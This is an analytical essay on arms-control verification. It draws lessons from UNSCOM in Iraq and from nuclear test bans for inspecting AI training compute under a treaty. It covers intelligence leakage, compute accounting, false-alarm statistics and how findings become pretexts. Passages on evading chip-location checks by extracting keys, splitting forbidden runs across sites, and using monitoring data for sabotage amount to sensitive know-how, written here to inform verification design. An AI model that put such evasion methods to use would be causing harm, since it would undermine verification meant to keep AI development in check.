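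A second report by Gellman (1999), published on 2 March, described a different operation. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and until 1996 inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began to send the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman's sources said that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them. The antennas picked up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured units. This traffic had almost nothing to do with banned weapons. One official explained that American intelligence wanted its own source because it did not want to rely on a multinational body that might not last.

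Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, identifies two differences between the operations. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the radio interception but not, by this account, about the hidden antennas, and only the radio interception served UNSCOM's mandate. The evidence for the radio interception is also stronger, because the United States admitted it. The evidence for the hidden antennas comes from unnamed American officials and from classified documents that Gellman described. He adds, as circumstantial support, that UNSCOM technicians had noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission that coincided with U-2 flights overhead.

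Ekéus did not believe the story of the antennas. He said Iraqi technicians dismantled the relay stations all the time and would have noticed anything out of place. Butler's spokesman said he had no knowledge of the matter. In January Butler had denied ever approving help that served a state's own purposes, and RFE/RL called his denial of assistance to American intelligence categorical. According to associates, Butler said privately that he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers" if the story was true.

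The American replies became more guarded. In January a senior official said the United States had not put people on UN teams as its agents, and in late February a State Department spokesman dismissed espionage charges as useful only to Saddam's propaganda. After the March report, spokesmen would not repeat a categorical denial or confirm anything. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who said everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM break Iraq's concealment, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known.

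Ekéus went further in 2002. According to BBC News, he accused the United States of seeking information on how Iraq organised its security services and on where Saddam was. In an interview carried in Scoop's *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*, he said that the Americans had placed two people on his teams as experts and had tried to plant listening devices. As the former head of UNSCOM he was well placed to know, though he could not say which agency the two came from. His account supports the general charge of infiltration but does not confirm the claim about the antennas.

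### From inspection folders to bombing targets

Evidence that planners used UNSCOM's information to help choose targets in December 1998 comes mainly from the analyst William Arkin. Arkin obtained the target list and spoke or wrote to almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew the planning. He reported that the folders UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used to attack those buildings.

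The list is consistent with that claim. Arkin classed 49 of its 100 targets as parts of the regime itself. Planners had created a category called "WMD security" for the organisations thought to be protecting Iraq's weapons, and the attack hit all 18 targets in it. These included the headquarters and computer centre of the Special Security Organization, which hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. In 1991 the United States had bombed only two installations connected with his protection. General Zinni, who commanded the operation, allowed attacks only on sites that his staff had identified with high certainty, and UNSCOM was monitoring all the suspected missile plants on the list with cameras.

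This makes it likely that the planners used knowledge from inspections, but it doesn't prove that they chose any particular building because of it. The United States also had satellites, defectors and its own interceptions, and some of Saddam's palaces had been targets in 1991. Even if the planners did use the information, that doesn't show that Washington had sent inspectors in to find targets. The American point about overlap has some merit, because an honest inspector looking for hidden weapons had good reason to study the Special Security Organization, and the resulting notes would also have been useful to anyone planning to weaken the regime.

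The Kosovo Verification Mission attracted similar accusations. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe sent the mission's unarmed monitors in late 1998 to watch a ceasefire between Yugoslav forces and the Kosovo Liberation Army, an ethnic Albanian guerrilla force. They left on 20 March 1999, and four days later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia without the Security Council's authorisation. A year afterwards *The Sunday Times* reported that CIA officers on the mission, whom it did not name, had advised the guerrillas, and that the monitors gave the guerrillas satellite telephones and navigation equipment as they left. William Walker, the American diplomat who led the mission, conceded that the CIA could have put people on it but said that nobody had told him. His remark makes it plausible that the CIA infiltrated the mission but does not confirm the rest of the report.

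### Why honest monitoring can still be dangerous

Infiltration makes the problem worse, but a country can have reason to fear even inspectors who follow every rule. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this fear mathematically. In the model, one state might secretly arm, and a second state can watch it and respond with sanctions, strikes, an invasion or its own arms build-up. The two can avoid these outcomes by making a deal, but only if it meets two requirements.

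The first is transparency: the second state must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first would rather comply. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt. S is the total benefit the two states gain from the deal, and G is how much better off the cheater would be if newly armed than if caught and punished. The cost of an attempt is k, and δ is the weight the states give to the future. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success and monitors have a 50% chance of detecting it, the chance that it comes to light is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%.

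The second requirement is that the inspected state remains secure. Letting monitors in can improve the watching state's prospects in a war by showing it where the inspected state is weak. If access improves those prospects too much, the watching state does better by attacking than by keeping the deal, and the inspected state does better by shutting the monitors out. A deal is therefore possible only if the openness needed to make cheating too risky is no more than the inspected state can safely allow.

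Whether such a range exists depends on what is being limited and on the country. If a state can spot cheating from outside, it needs no inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because shipyards took years to build them in plain view. They failed to limit aircraft, which civilian factories could also produce. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. A deal is also harder to reach when a state keeps secrets in the same place as the banned activity, or when its government hides most of its affairs. In the model, some deal is always possible if inspections would reveal nothing useful in a war, however strong the temptation to cheat.

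Iraq fits the theory well. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them. But he also slept in them, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman point out that senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

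Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that the war would have been avoided without this trade-off is too strong, because perfect inspections might not have satisfied an American government that already wanted to remove Saddam. Their model also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, although they say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results. It further assumes that everyone learns at once when secret arming succeeds, because a newly armed state wants to use its new bargaining power. This assumption fits AI poorly, because a government with a powerful secret system might prefer to use it for hacking or research and say nothing. Exposure would then be less likely, so monitoring would have to be more intrusive.

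### What the monitoring data would tell a rival

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI training between missile silos and biological weapons, two cases that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) used to compare technologies. Silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from anything civilian. Biological weapons work can be hidden in a factory that also makes vaccines or beer. A big AI cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency.

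Satellites can already photograph a data center's buildings, cooling equipment, substations and the construction of new halls. From these images, an analyst can estimate how much power the site could use and therefore roughly how many chips it could run. The images can't show who is using the chips or for what. The intelligence value of inspections is therefore whatever a rival could learn from an inspectorate's data that it couldn't learn from satellites.

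Suppose Country A has declared a training run on 30,000 of its 36,000 chips. With an exact count by chip type, Country B would know how soon its rival could train another large model and how much it could expand a run in an emergency. Serial numbers could also show which batches had evaded export controls, and through which resellers. For a government that wanted to tighten those controls, this information might be more useful than the compliance finding.

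The network layout would show whether the 30,000 chips could work together on one model or only as several separate clusters. A few overloaded links can slow a whole training run, so a diagram detailed enough for inspectors to tell whether a cluster could run a forbidden job would also show a saboteur which equipment to disable.

Utilisation logs record how busy the chips are. From these logs, Country B could see when the run started, when engineers paused it and when it was nearing the end, even without access to any code or data. It could then estimate when a new model would be ready and time an attack to set Country A back the most. The damage might still be limited, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and a copy stored elsewhere would survive the loss of the building.

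Outages reveal weaknesses that the owner would want to keep secret. If chips shut down on hot afternoons, the cooling system has little capacity to spare. The length of each outage shows how quickly staff find a fault and whether they have replacement parts. An intruder who knew the usual pattern of failures could also imitate it to make sabotage look accidental.

A rival would combine these sources. Daley warns that even a series of summary attestations could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, particularly alongside figures on power use, hiring and publications. A country handing over data must also consider what better AI systems may extract from it years later.

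The war with Iran in 2026 showed that attackers can hit data centres without intelligence from inspections. Amazon Web Services said in March that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. In April Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate AI campus in Abu Dhabi in a video that included satellite imagery of the site. No treaty inspectors had visited any of these sites. Inspections would therefore add little to a missile attack on a known building. They would help more with finding undeclared sites, telling a military hall from a commercial one next door, and sabotage, which requires knowing how the system works.

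### Who employs the inspectors and where intelligence flows

After UNSCOM's collapse, a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. France also wanted a system that did not depend on officials on loan. The plan for UNMOVIC made most staff UN employees, subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. Extra experts for particular inspections would also get UN contracts. The head of UNMOVIC could expressly approve experts whom someone else paid for, but only in special circumstances.

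Paying inspectors through the UN removes the simplest conflict of interest, because they no longer depend on a ministry at home for their next promotion. Ekéus doubted that this changed much, since his own staff had signed the same obligations. The case of the hidden antennas supports his doubt, because the people accused of installing them were in Iraq under UNSCOM's authority and had apparently ignored its rules. An intelligence service can also recruit a UN employee instead of lending its own staff, and UN contracts don't change who supplies the equipment.

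An AI inspectorate would face a worse version of the same difficulty. Relatively few people understand very large training clusters, and many of them work for companies in the United States or China. If the inspectorate hired only people with no ties to either country, it might not be able to judge what it saw.

UNMOVIC's second reform restricted the exchange of intelligence with governments. Its chairman, Hans Blix, told reporters that governments could give it intelligence but that it would give none back. The Los Angeles Times' *New U.N. Agency Plans Surprise Inspections in Iraq* (2000) reports that he also said it would accept only intelligence on relevant matters. Rice's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (2000) notes that the plan did allow conversations to clarify what a government had supplied. The rule would have forbidden the arrangement in which Washington collected signals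 under UNSCOM's cover, passed on a selection and kept the rest.

A rule against sharing information with governments would not stop a government from using inspections to provoke a reaction. Under Shake the Tree, the arrival of inspectors made Iraqi officials talk on the radio, and the Americans listened. A government could get the same result from outside the country by sending the inspectorate a plausible tip. If Country B reported that Country A was hiding chips in a certain building, Country B could then use satellites and intercepted messages to see which trucks left, which officials made calls and which other buildings became busy. The inspectorate would not have broken its rule, because it would have sent nothing to Country B. Checking a tip against a second source before acting on it would make this harder, but would delay the inspection when the tip was true.

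### Secrecy rules and managed access

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has more developed confidentiality rules because it inspects private chemical companies with trade secrets. An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to request only the minimum information it needs. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If an employee seriously breaks the rules, the Director-General can lift their immunity so that a national court can try them. A commission settles disputes over leaks.

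These rules are well suited to deterring an inspector who might sell a formula to a competitor, but they deter spies much less, because a government would be unlikely to prosecute an agent it had planted. The annex also exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff. A leaked secret costs a chemical company money, but a state may not discover that details of its defences have leaked until it is attacked.

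Managed access protects information at an earlier stage, by keeping inspectors from seeing it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of entering all of them. It must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it shielded has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

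The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows that rivals can agree on inspections that protect their secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the negotiators settled on intrusive inspection of a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. American officials accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

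Managed access did less for the inspected state in Iraq. In February 1998, Annan and the Iraqi government agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors into eight presidential compounds. The arrangement let the inspectors in, but with less surprise. At least four of the eight, including Radwaniyah and the Republican Palace in Baghdad, appeared on Arkin's list of targets for the December bombing. The United States had known about some of these compounds for years, so the visits may have contributed nothing to the bombing. But an Iraqi official would not have concluded from this record that managed access kept Iraq safe.

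For AI, inspectors could count the chips in a hall while screens and cables stayed covered, and a sealed device could read serial numbers and report only whether each one matched the inventory. Country A's 5,200 stored chips would be easy to check this way, because they weren't running anything. Running chips are harder to inspect without learning too much. An inspector may need to know whether these chips can work together on one model. That depends partly on the network, which Country A wants to hide, so the inspector couldn't find out with the cables covered.

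### Attestation and filterability

Designers of AI verification hope that cryptography can protect secrets that covering the cables with a cloth can't. A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a data centre's operator could prove that a training run had stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations without revealing the exact number, the code or the data. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a privacy-preserving system for use between rival states, which engineers could add to existing data centres. He presents it as a working draft and asks specialists to point out errors.

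How much an attestation leaks depends on the question and how often it is asked. A single year-end confirmation that no run crossed the threshold would tell Country B little else, but it would arrive too late to stop a forbidden run. A weekly count of operations performed would give useful warning but also reveal Country A's research schedule. Daley argues that verification has to work during training, because once a model exists its owner can copy it. The most useful attestations would therefore tend to be frequent ones, which leak more.

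Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system itself must separate the answer about compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. The inspected state must also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Before an agreement took effect, its technical body would have to state which attackers it was defending against and what each monitoring method could reveal to them. It would test how much information leaked when someone queried the system repeatedly or combined its answers with other data. Records could be stored only for a limited time.

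For the camera relays in Iraq, this would have meant giving Iraq a record of every signal the stations received and sent, and the right to take the stations apart. For Country A, it might mean that the monitoring device produces one of three results (compliant, not compliant or unable to tell) and that Country A can inspect the device and its records at any time. If Country B designed the chips, Country A would want to check them too.

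Daley writes that whether monitoring of frontier AI can be filterable against a hostile state "remains conjecture". He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but a whole regime would involve many such tasks and an adversary with an intelligence service. No agreement can control what national spies work out from other sources, and some leakage is unavoidable. Letting the inspected state examine the equipment can also help it cheat, because an engineer who knows exactly what a device records can look for activities it misses.

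Daley also expects the safeguards to create political trouble. A government that fears spying will restrict the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The other side then demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis could speed up this cycle, because it helps monitors detect violations and helps spies extract secrets from the same records. Filterability is meant to slow the cycle, but he concedes it would not end it.

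The dispute over the antennas suggests how hard the requirement would be to meet. Iraqi technicians could open the relay stations and, according to Ekéus, did so constantly. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraq missed antennas in a box standing outdoors even though it was actively looking for spying equipment. Checking a modern chip for a hidden function would be far harder, because the function could be a few circuits among billions. A state with its own chip industry might be able to check some designs. Most others would have to rely on a laboratory in another country and would need some way to check that it was trustworthy.

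## How unanswered questions become accusations

A government can turn questions that inspectors failed to answer into an accusation. When inspectors report that a banned material is "unaccounted for", they mean that a country's records and the physical evidence do not match. The material may be in a bunker, or it may no longer exist. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British leaders often spoke as if Iraq was hiding whatever it could not account for. The clearest example is the anthrax bacteria that Iraq had grown for use as a weapon.

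### Ten thousand litres of anthrax

Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres of anthrax, nearly all of it in 1990 at a plant called Al Hakam. It claimed to have destroyed the remaining stock in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present. UNSCOM tested these claims with a material balance, which works like Country A's chip inventory except that it starts from an estimate of how much the country could have made. According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), UNSCOM calculated that Iraq's fermenters could have produced 22,000 to 39,000 litres. A second estimate, based on missing growth media, the nutrients that bacteria feed on, was 15,000 to 25,000 litres. Neither estimate of capacity showed how much anthrax Iraq had made.

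The destruction was just as hard to measure. UNSCOM found live anthrax where Iraq said it had dumped its stock, but this did not establish how much Iraq had dumped or when.

UNMOVIC took over these questions and finished its own assessment on 6 March 2003, two weeks before the invasion. It had information it considered credible that Iraq had held 7,000 litres more biological agent during the Gulf War than it declared, most likely all anthrax. Other evidence was consistent with this. Inspectors had found traces of anthrax in equipment at a vaccine plant, and a senior scientist there said that the plant's fermenters had been running in early January 1991. Those fermenters and the ones at Al Hakam could together have made about 7,000 litres in two weeks, using some 140 kilograms of yeast extract. Iraq had reported 167 kilograms of the extract lost or stolen.

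UNMOVIC also believed that Iraq had moved about 10,000 litres of anthrax away from Al Hakam because of the war. It thought Iraq was unlikely to have brought it back for destruction in July 1991, when inspectors might have arrived at any time. UNMOVIC therefore stated a "strong presumption" that the anthrax "was not destroyed and may still exist".

This gave good reasons to disbelieve Iraq's account. But Iraq could have poured the anthrax away somewhere else, so evidence that it had not destroyed the anthrax at Al Hakam that summer was not evidence that it still had it. UNMOVIC partly allowed for this by asking for proof if Iraq had destroyed the anthrax later than it declared.

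Political leaders left out most of the qualifications. In September 2002 Blair told Parliament that growth media for 26,000 litres of anthrax were among the things "missing and unaccounted for", according to Hansard (2002), the official record. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres but "could have produced 25,000", the top of one of UNSCOM's two ranges. Later in the speech, which the National Security Archive reproduces, he said, "There can be no doubt that Saddam Hussein has biological weapons".

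Besides the missing anthrax, Powell cited four human sources for his claim that Iraq had biological weapons factories on trucks and railway cars. An official could honestly have found the two kinds of evidence convincing together. But the main source, an Iraqi engineer, later admitted that he had invented his story. Without the mobile factories, the case for biological weapons rested largely on the old discrepancies.

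Blair spoke before the Commons vote on war on 18 March, in a speech republished as *This is a tough choice, but it is also a stark one* (2016). He listed what inspectors had left unaccounted for in 1998, starting with 10,000 litres of anthrax. The list also included botulinum toxin, although UNMOVIC had concluded twelve days earlier that any left over from 1991 would no longer be active. Blair then dismissed as "palpably absurd" the idea that Saddam Hussein had decided "in the last few years" to destroy his weapons, but Iraq maintained that it had destroyed them in 1991. Three months after the speech, the US Defence Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, suggested that Iraq might have destroyed its weapons before the war, as The Independent pointed out.

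The figure for VX, a nerve agent, also lost its context. Iraq said that it had made 1.5 tonnes in 1990, that the batch had spoiled quickly and that it had destroyed the batch in 1991. Blair listed the same 1.5 tonnes as missing in September 2002, and in February 2003 he again demanded that Saddam account for it, as Hansard (2003) records. UNMOVIC was less concerned with the amount dumped than with whether Iraq had learned to make VX pure enough to store. VX made by the simpler method, which Iraq had used on a large scale, would last eight weeks at most, and UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq had made significant quantities by the better method before the Gulf War.

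### Why Iraq could not prove it

The US-led Iraq Survey Group found no stocks of either agent after the war. It judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining bulk biological agent in 1991 and 1992, though it could not fully document this. Iraqi scientists in American custody said they had dumped the missing anthrax near Saddam's palace at Radwaniyah and had been afraid to admit it. If so, UNMOVIC was right to reject Iraq's story about Al Hakam, but the anthrax it presumed had survived no longer existed.

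Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence that could have supported its declarations. It gave UNSCOM handwritten notes of spoken orders to destroy any evidence of VX. It had also lied, denying until July 1995 that it had ever had a biological weapons programme. The following month Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over boxes of documents that he had kept at his chicken farm. After that, inspectors had little reason to trust a new declaration. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted Iran to go on fearing weapons he no longer had, which gave him a reason to leave some doubts unresolved.

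The Congressional Research Service (2003) found that inspectors repeatedly reported from January to March that Iraq cooperated well on process but produced little substantive evidence that it had disarmed. In February, Iraq proposed a way to measure the VX it had poured into the ground, and UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003) reports that a similar proposal for anthrax would follow. UNMOVIC doubted that anyone could measure the amounts within a reasonable margin of error.

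On 12 March, Blair said one way for Iraq to show it was complying was to produce either the missing anthrax or documents on what had happened to it, according to Hansard (2003). A government that had destroyed both the anthrax and the documents could not do this.

### The equivalent gaps in AI training

Inspectors of AI training would depend on similar bookkeeping. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and inspectors check it. The data centre then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

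Reaching the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips like Country A's. The country's 30,000 training chips supply about 263 million chip-hours a year. If faulty equipment loses 1% of the logs, 2.6 million chip-hours are unaccounted for, far too few for a forbidden training run. But a country with a million such chips that also lost 1% of its logs would have a gap of 88 million chip-hours. A rival could then truthfully announce that this country had failed to account for enough computing to train a forbidden model. Blair made the same kind of statement when he expressed missing growth media as litres of anthrax.

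A chip can also seem to be missing when it isn't. In one scheme that Scher and Thiergart discuss, a chip proves its location by answering signals from servers around the world, and the delay sets a limit on how far away it can be. Network congestion could lengthen the delay and make it look as though a chip that never moved might be abroad. A smuggler who extracted a chip's private key, the secret number it uses to sign its answers, could instead make the chip appear to be at home after it had left the country.

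Other alarms would come from work that inspectors cannot classify. Scher and Thiergart think that if a state was trying to disguise a forbidden training run, it would be hard to tell it from permitted work by power consumption alone. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then learn what known jobs look like.

Repeating part of the computation gives better evidence, but honest work can fail this test too. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of addition can change the result. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first and then the 1,000 gives 1,010. Chips that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. Some models also route an input to different internal components depending on which other inputs arrive with it.

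Baker and colleagues conclude that operators can remove these causes of mismatch, at least when they run a finished model. Operators would have to arrange in advance to record their random seeds (the starting values for any random choices), let inspectors repeat whole batches of inputs, and use whole-number arithmetic with agreed rounding. Without these arrangements, a mismatch would be weak evidence that they had cheated.

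A developer could also split one run across several sites. A site with 5,000 of Country A's chips would need about nineteen months to reach the threshold, but six such sites working together would need about 96 days if they lost no efficiency. Six data centres that are busy at the same time may be sharing a forbidden run, or they may have six different customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the links between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a slow one to the outside, enough to answer users' questions but not to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors could then check the connections instead of guessing what the chips were doing.

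Researchers have measured some of the relevant error rates. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory faults. One found up to about one fault per billion hours of a device's operation, and the other found up to about thirty. At the higher rate, 30,000 devices running for 120 days would have about three faults. Even if each chip contains several such devices, hardware faults would explain only a handful of mismatches. Nobody has built a complete inspection regime, so nobody can have measured its rate of false alarms. Tests in a cooperative laboratory would also provide little evidence of how often a state could deceive inspectors.

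### Forty-eight false alarms a year

An invented example shows why error rates matter. Suppose an inspectorate makes 4,800 checks a year, split equally among twelve countries. A check on honest activity raises a false alarm 1% of the time. A violation happens once every two years on average and affects one check, which detects it 90% of the time.

In an average year the inspectorate gets about 48 false alarms and 0.45 real ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. An official who knows only that 99% of honest activity passes the test might easily assume that an alarm is 99% likely to be real.

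The remedy is to check every alarm with a second test before acting on it. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it clears 99% of the false alarms, and about 46% of the remaining alarms are real. But requiring both tests to agree lowers the share of violations caught from 90% to 81%.

This improvement depends on the tests being independent. If both tests use the same inventory and it contains a mistake, the second test will repeat any false alarm the mistake caused. The table shows what happens if a tenth or half of the false alarms have such a shared cause.

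| Procedure | False alarms a year | Violations detected a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 48 | 0.45 | 0.9% |
| Two independent tests | 0.48 | 0.41 | 46% |
| Two tests, a tenth of false alarms shared | 5.2 | 0.41 | 7% |
| Two tests, half of false alarms shared | 24.2 | 0.41 | 1.6% |

American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests shared an error of this kind. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from their shock waves. Their formula relied too heavily on tests in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the shock than the rock at the main Soviet site, so their estimates for that site were too high. More readings with the same formula would have repeated the error. In 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely" violation. In 1988 the Office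 of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

Baker and colleagues describe their six sources of evidence, from chip security features to national intelligence, as "largely independent", and a power meter and a whistleblower are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. But if a faulty inventory prompts the inspectorate to question staff and a spy agency to look for a hidden site, both start from the same mistake and may read ambiguous evidence as confirmation of it.

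Governments can also disagree in good faith about whether the same alarm is real. A government that believes violations are ten times as common as in the example would calculate that about 9% of first alarms are real, rising to about 89% for alarms confirmed by a second independent test. It may have good reason for that belief, based on intelligence it cannot publish, or it may simply distrust the other country.

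A government that wants a pretext can use false alarms. With 400 checks a year, a completely honest country has a 98% chance of setting off at least one, and on average it sets off four. A rival that wants to justify new sanctions would rarely have to wait more than a few months for one. It could then publicise that alarm in a statement that might be entirely true but doesn't mention the dozens that came to nothing in other countries, including its own.

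### How much doubt is acceptable

Better instruments would reduce false alarms, but governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a history of the nuclear test ban negotiations, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argued that disputes over whether verification was good enough grew out of deeper disagreements about the benefits and risks of the agreement itself. People who thought an unlimited arms race was more dangerous than Soviet cheating could accept a small chance of undetected cheating, while those who thought the opposite could find a flaw in any method.

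Daley recounts that in the test-ban negotiations of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some inspections were necessary, but they could not show that seven were enough and three too few. Daley describes both figures as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

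The standard for verification can also change while the instruments stay the same. In the 1970s, American officials asked for "adequate" verification, meaning a good chance of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification, which it treated as a stricter requirement.

A government may sincerely prefer a strict standard, but one that tightens its standard after the evidence comes in, or applies it to only one country, is more likely to be looking for a pretext. An AI agreement could make such shifts easier to see by stating in advance how large a discrepancy must be to matter. The IAEA does this with its "significant quantity", which for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly the amount a country might need for a first bomb. For Country A, the equivalent would be 69 million chip-hours, or about ten years of computing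 on its 800 missing chips.

### Reporting an uncertain result

The inspectorate can make its results harder to distort by stating how confident it is in each finding. It should grade its confidence that a declaration is false separately from its confidence that a banned item exists. On the evidence of March 2003, UNMOVIC could have written that Iraq's account of its anthrax was very probably false and that inspectors did not know whether any anthrax remained. The phrase "strong presumption" sounded firmer than that, although it rested on three inferences: that Iraq had made extra anthrax, had moved much of its stock, and had not disposed of it elsewhere. If each inference had an independent 80% chance of being right (an invented figure), the chance that all three were right would be only 51%.

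An error range is useful only if readers know what it measures. UNSCOM's ranges covered how much anthrax Iraq could have produced. An honest range for the amount that still existed in 2003 would have started at zero. An AI inspectorate that reported 88 million missing chip-hours should also state how many it would expect to be missing because of ordinary faults. It should publish the total number of alarms in every country, so that nobody could present a routine event as exceptional.

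The dispute over VX showed the value of having other laboratories replicate a result. In 1998 UNSCOM had fragments of destroyed Iraqi missile warheads analysed, and the first results showed traces of decomposed VX and of a chemical used to stabilise it. In a second round, two laboratories found no sign of nerve agent. A third found a substance in one sample that could have come from a nerve agent or, according to some experts, from a detergent. The second round did not disprove the first result, and UNMOVIC kept the question open. Powell told the Security Council only that UNSCOM had "gained forensic evidence" that Iraq had put VX into weapons. Such an omission would be easier to spot if the inspectorate had to publish all the laboratory results together.

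An accused state should be able to answer in the same document that contains the finding. Iraq answered Powell separately, in a text available on ReliefWeb. It rightly pointed out that the chief inspectors had reported no sign of banned weapons, but it also claimed that "the inspectors have never faced any obstacles", which anyone who remembered the 1990s knew was false. A right of reply would let an honest state supply the missing sales record or maintenance log before a rival holds a press conference, though it would not help a state that uses it to lie. The inspectorate should set a short deadline so that the accused state cannot use the reply to delay.

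Old questions also need a closing date. The Arms Control Association notes that UNMOVIC inherited many unresolved questions from UNSCOM and that most remained unanswered. UNMOVIC recognised a danger of "moving of the goalposts" and told Iraq what it could do about each issue. Blix, its chairman, estimated on 7 March that resolving the key tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", according to Scoop's *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain*. On the closing date, the inspectorate would record that it could not resolve the question, without declaring the state innocent. It would then compensate with closer monitoring and reopen the matter only if new evidence appeared.

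Such a closing date is riskier for AI than for botulinum toxin, because the toxin decays, while a model trained during a gap in the logs stays usable for as long as someone keeps a copy. Without limits on training, newer models would soon overtake it, but if a treaty held everyone else back, the secret model could remain valuable for years. Questions about missing logs should therefore stay open longer than questions about minor paperwork errors, and a state that destroyed its records should not benefit from the closing date.

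One objection to this caution is that it helps violators. A state could hide a serious breach among several ambiguous ones, answer each query at the last permitted moment and finish its training run while inspectors were still grading their findings. Iraq exploited inspectors' patience, and it took four years for them to make Iraq admit that it had had a biological weapons programme. Because a state might spread a violation over several ambiguous incidents, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for unproven violations. In extreme cases, they would also let inspectors demand that a country switch off some or all of its AI clusters during an investigation.

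In the invented example, penalties after a single alarm would fall on innocent countries more than 99% of the time, and shutting down a data centre after every alarm would cause about 48 shutdowns a year. But the inspectorate can be careful about what it announces and still run the second test within days and look for patterns. Unless the alarms have a common cause, an honest country that averages four false alarms a year has less than one chance in a thousand of setting off twelve. A country with twelve therefore deserves a thorough investigation, even if each alarm is weak evidence on its own.

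The objection still partly holds, because even a quick investigation may end after the training run does. A treaty could therefore allow a short pause in a suspected training run once two independent tests both indicate a violation. In the example, that would mean about one pause a year, and nearly half of the pauses would stop a real violation.

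## How a finding can supply the moment for an attack: Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-government Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its nuclear inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iran early the next morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. Neither government argued that the breach itself gave it authority to attack, as the United States and Britain had argued about Iraq. Iran alleges that the finding gave Israel a well-timed excuse for an attack it already wanted to make.

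### What the inspectors had found

Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Its safeguards agreement under the treaty requires it to declare all its nuclear material and let the IAEA check the declaration. Since 2019 the agency had been asking Iran to explain uranium particles found at places it had never declared. In November 2024 the Board asked the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of these questions by spring 2025. He delivered it on 31 May as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

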